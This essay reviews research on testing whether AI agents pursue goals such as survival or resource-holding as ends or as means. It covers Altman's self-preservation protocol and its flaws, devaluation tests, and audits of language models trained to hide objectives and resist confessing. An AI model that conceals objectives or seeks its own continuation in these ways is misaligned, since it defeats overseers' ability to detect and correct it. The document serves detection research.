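The surest way to know an agent's goal is to write a planner, a program that calculates the best strategy for a given reward. In the game with red and blue discs, one planner would earn a bonus of 0.24 for every step it holds a disc, and the other would earn points only by exchanging discs. The first planner must keep its bonus, because a bonus that never changes a choice would make the two planners act alike.

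Planners have no habits and never misunderstand a dark counter, so a test that sorts them perfectly by goal may still fail on trained networks, which do have habits and misunderstandings. But the goals of trained networks are less certain. Langosco and colleagues, for example, rewarded their agents only for chests and got agents that chased keys. A tester should therefore calibrate the test on both planners and trained networks.

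The tester also needs to know how often an agent with no interest in a resource collects it anyway. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a maze written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Stepping on the key's square picks it up automatically, so some of these pickups may have been accidents. But 75% of the model's wrong steps took it toward the key.

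If agents that want keys only for opening things keep pursuing them in 17% of tests instead of 5%, continued pursuit is weaker evidence of a terminal goal. In the earlier example with keys and chests, it would raise the chance of a terminal goal from 10% to 33% instead of 52%.

In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Taking that path had no disadvantage, unlike picking up a useless disc in the disc game.

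Some motives are easy to recognize from behavior. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025) prompted a small language model to play characters with one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks. Classifiers trained on the characters' behavior identified the motive 98% to 100% of the time, but the outlook at most 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. A character that wants wealth keeps going after resources, but a character that helps somebody may be kind or may expect a favor in return.

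No character in the experiment wanted wealth only as a means, so the 98% doesn't estimate how well a tester could tell ends from means. That task is more like identifying the outlook, because wanting something as an end and wanting it as a means can lead to the same action. The classifiers also did worse on behavior from a different language model, so error rates measured on one model may not apply to another.

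### The Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol

Christopher Altman built the two kinds of agent for survival. His test, the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, appears in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*. The Type A agent maximizes the time it stays alive, and the Type B agent maximizes reward, for which it has to stay alive:

$$\text{Type A: } \sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t] \qquad\qquad \text{Type B: } \sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t$$

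Here $\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]$ is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 afterward, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The agents move around a 10-by-10 grid that contains a goal square and a trap that shuts them down. Altman recorded 30 runs of 100 steps for each type, with seven numbers per step: the agent's two coordinates, its move, its reward, a safety signal, its closeness to the goal, and whether it is alive.

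He then trained a quantum Boltzmann machine on these records. This small statistical model learns which features of its input tend to occur together. It runs on an ordinary computer, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics. Altman divides its eight hidden units into two groups of four and mainly measures the *entropy* of one group, which is how uncertain that group's state is if you ignore the other. He expects Type A agents to score higher because he thinks a terminal goal of survival connects the whole pattern, while survival as a means is a part that could be separated from it. The full protocol adds other measures and filters out agents that merely move in cycles.

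In the main experiment, the protocol classified every agent correctly, and average entropy was 0.381 higher for Type A than for Type B. In a separate rerun, every Type A run scored above every Type B run. The results were much worse in other conditions.

| Condition | Result | Altman's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that partly imitate Type A | 40% to 75% wrongly flagged as Type A | Below 25% |
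| Control agents with high-entropy behavior | 40% wrongly flagged as Type A | Below 25% |
| Larger grids | Gap of 0.863 at 10 by 10, 0.232 at 20 by 20 and 0.0025 at 50 by 50 | Above 0.05 |
| A one-dimensional corridor, without retraining | Gap of −0.035 | Above 0.05 |

The first row alone would make a positive result weak evidence. Suppose a tenth of agents have the terminal goal and the rest are imitators. Even if the protocol never missed a Type A agent, a flagged agent would have only a 13% to 22% chance of having the goal, up from 10% before the test.

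The size of the gap is also unstable. On grids of the same size, the gap was 0.381 in one test and 0.863 at the start of the grid experiment, and a rerun with supposedly identical settings gave 0.577. Altman also built agents with a mixture of the two goals and found that average entropy rose with the weight on survival, with a correlation of 0.934. But the average rose only from 0.60 to 0.84 over the full range of weights, while individual runs with the same mixture had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.43. The entropy of a single run is therefore weak evidence of how much that agent values survival.

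Altman does not consider the protocol ready for use outside these experiments. He argues that the entropy detects something that simpler models do not, but his comparison with one such model gives reason to doubt this. He tried an ordinary Boltzmann machine, without the quantum term, and reports an accuracy of 50% and an area under the curve of 0. The area under the curve is the chance that a random Type A run scores above a random Type B run, so a useless measure would get 0.5. A result of 0 means that every Type B run scored above every Type A run. The ordinary machine therefore separated the two types perfectly, but in the opposite order from the one he expected.

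The published formula also doesn't measure how the two groups of hidden units are connected. For an input $v$, the energy of the hidden units is

$$H(v) = -\sum_j a_j(v)\,h_j - \Gamma\sum_j \sigma^x_j$$

where $h_j$ is the setting of unit $j$, $a_j(v)$ is how strongly the input pushes it toward one setting, and the second sum is the quantum term. Every term involves only one unit. Once the input is fixed, the units are therefore independent, and the entropy of a group is simply the sum of the uncertainties of its four units. Two people tossing coins in separate rooms are in the same position: each result is uncertain, but neither depends on the other. If the code follows this formula, a high score means that the record pushes the hidden units only weakly toward one setting. It is not evidence that survival is tied to everything else the agent does.

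### Two agents that behave identically

Altman justifies the protocol by arguing that watching behavior can't reliably tell the two types apart, so a tester should look at hidden structure instead. But the hidden units belong to the Boltzmann machine, not the agents, and the machine learns only from records of the agents' behavior.

The entropy $S(\tau)$ depends only on the record $\tau$, so two agents that leave the same record get the same score, whatever they want. If the agents act partly at random but with the same probabilities, their scores have the same distribution, and any cutoff will flag both equally often. The same holds for every other measure calculated from these records.

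The perfect separation therefore shows that the two agents behaved differently. This isn't surprising, because the Type B agent has a reason to go to the goal square, the Type A agent only has to avoid the trap, and the records include both reward and closeness to the goal. The imitators behaved more like Type A agents, and the protocol often misclassified them as Type A.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of all reward functions for which each of the agent's actions in training was the best available. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. The training record cannot be used to distinguish between them, because by definition they fit it equally well.

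A tester can learn more about an agent's goal by changing the environment. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that a tester who designs the environments can in principle identify the goal. The result assumes that the agent always acts optimally and adapts perfectly to each new environment, which Arghal and colleagues think is unlikely for agents based on language models. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well past behavior predicts what an agent will do in a new environment, even if its actions follow from an internal model of the world.

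A devaluation test is one such change. If the tester removed the goal square from Altman's grid and made sure the agents knew that no reward would ever come, only the Type A agent would still have a reason to avoid the trap. The tester could then probably tell the agents apart by counting how often each one walks into the trap, without measuring entropy.

### What a language model may have read

Unlike a grid agent, a language model may try to keep money or stay alive only because it has read about people who do. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) covers a similar problem in psychiatry, which is how to show that a state produced in a machine corresponds to a human process such as anxiety. Its three requirements for showing this are also useful for testing whether training gave a model a terminal goal of holding credits.

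First, the researcher needs a copy of the agent that is identical except that it never had the training thought to have produced the state. If that copy also keeps useless credits, the training didn't cause the behavior. To show which part of the training was responsible, the researcher needs another copy that had all the training except that part. For example, this copy could do the same tasks for the same number of rewards, with none of the rewards depending on holding credits.

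Second, the researcher has to rule out that the model is merely extrapolating from text. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and its score fell after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a *person* would score after reading the same texts, and the models predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxious model from one that continues a familiar kind of story.

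When the state comes from training, one proposed control is a *told copy*, which is the model as it was before training, with an account of the training in its instructions. If a model that has only read about being rewarded for holding credits also refuses to give up useless ones, the description alone was enough to produce the result. If it gives them up, the training did something that the description didn't. Before running this comparison, the researcher has to check on another task that the told copy can act on such a description.

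Third, the researcher needs a test for which rival theories predict different results. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. For decades, psychologists explained this by saying the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. Another theory was that passivity is the natural response to prolonged shock and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories fit all the shock experiments. But they predicted different results if researchers silenced a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats *could* end the shocks. Those rats later became passive, as the second theory predicted.

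An agent might seek credits as a terminal goal, for another use, or out of habit. The lever in the disc game distinguishes a terminal goal from habit.

Schulz and Scheuber applied their requirements to 43 published studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or produce similar states in them. Most of the studies included an identical copy of the machine. No study of a machine trained on text ruled out extrapolation, and the three that compared rival theories were inconclusive. Two language models rated the studies, and no person has checked their ratings.

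### Two ways to make an outcome worthless

Schulz and Scheuber also outline a devaluation test for a language-model agent. Two identical copies of the agent learn by reward which response to give to each cue, one briefly and the other for much longer. The researcher then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent gets no feedback during the test, for the same reason that rats get no food during theirs.

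Schulz and Scheuber designed this experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behavior. If the cause is excessive habit, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and its knowledge of which response produces which outcome should be intact. If the cause is weak goal-directed control, both copies should keep responding, and that knowledge should be poor. Silencing the internal pathway from cue to response should stop the responding only if habit is the cause. Nobody has run this experiment, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current models rarely have parts separate enough to silence.

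Like the rat experiments, this design distinguishes habit from goal-directed action. To distinguish ends from means, the researcher would have to let the agent earn credits and spend them on something it wants, then make only the credits worthless.

Both ways of devaluing the credits have drawbacks. Telling the agent works only if it believes the message, and the models in the *SysAdmin* experiments often rejected genuine messages. An unannounced change avoids that problem, but if the agent finds out through further training, that training may remove its liking for credits before the test begins. It would be safer to freeze the model, give it some credits it didn't have to earn, and let it try to spend them.

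### Searching for a planted goal

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tried a more open-ended kind of calibration. They trained a language model to please *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

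The teams used several methods, including a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams identified the objective by inspecting these features. Unlike Altman's entropy, this evidence comes from inside the model, so it could in principle differ between two models that behave identically.

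The larger experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues suggests that such evidence helps only sometimes. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses at its behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The most helpful tool generated varied openings for the model to complete, and it raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confessing.

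One model had a hidden bias against regulating AI. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the model's answers confirmed the bias. Internal tools can also mislead. When the researchers altered models' activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

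These audits establish what a model was trained to do, but not why it does it. An investigator succeeds by naming the behavior, such as flattering users, but a model could flatter users as an end in itself or as a means to something else. Calibrating internal tools for a devaluation test would require pairs of models that behave the same way for different reasons.

Evidence from an agent's internal activity may be more immediately useful for checking whether it has understood the devaluation. Arghal and colleagues could decode a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the agent and the goal, from their model's activity. A similar method might show whether an agent that still pursues a key after the door is removed has registered that the door is gone.

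### Do the results carry over to ordinary training?

In all of these experiments, researchers gave the agent its goal deliberately, usually through brief training on one topic. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), such narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity that help investigators work out what the training was for. A goal that developed gradually over many tasks might not leave such traces.

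Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects whether it can be detected. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven kinds of training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they used another model, trained to interpret internal activity, to look for the quirk. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the quirk had been blended into the model's original training, which is closer to how a goal might arise by accident.

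Success rates on planted goals are therefore probably too optimistic for methods that look inside a model. Devaluation tests don't rely on those traces, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. Their main risk is that a planted goal may be much stronger than an accidental one. In the disc game, an agent with 20 steps left will give up 1 point for a useless disc only if it values holding the disc at more than about 0.05 points per step. A tester who calibrates only on agents that value it at 0.24 won't learn that the test misses weaker goals. It would be better to build agents that value the disc by different amounts and report the lowest value that the test detects.

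The agents could also acquire the goal more naturally. A tester could train them in a game with keys and chests, using a reward learned from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues warn that such a reward may give too much credit for holding a key, so the agents might come to want keys without anyone having planned it. The tester could inspect the learned reward but couldn't be sure that the agents had adopted it as their goal. As the training becomes more realistic, the tester knows less about what the agents want and so has a weaker standard for checking the test.
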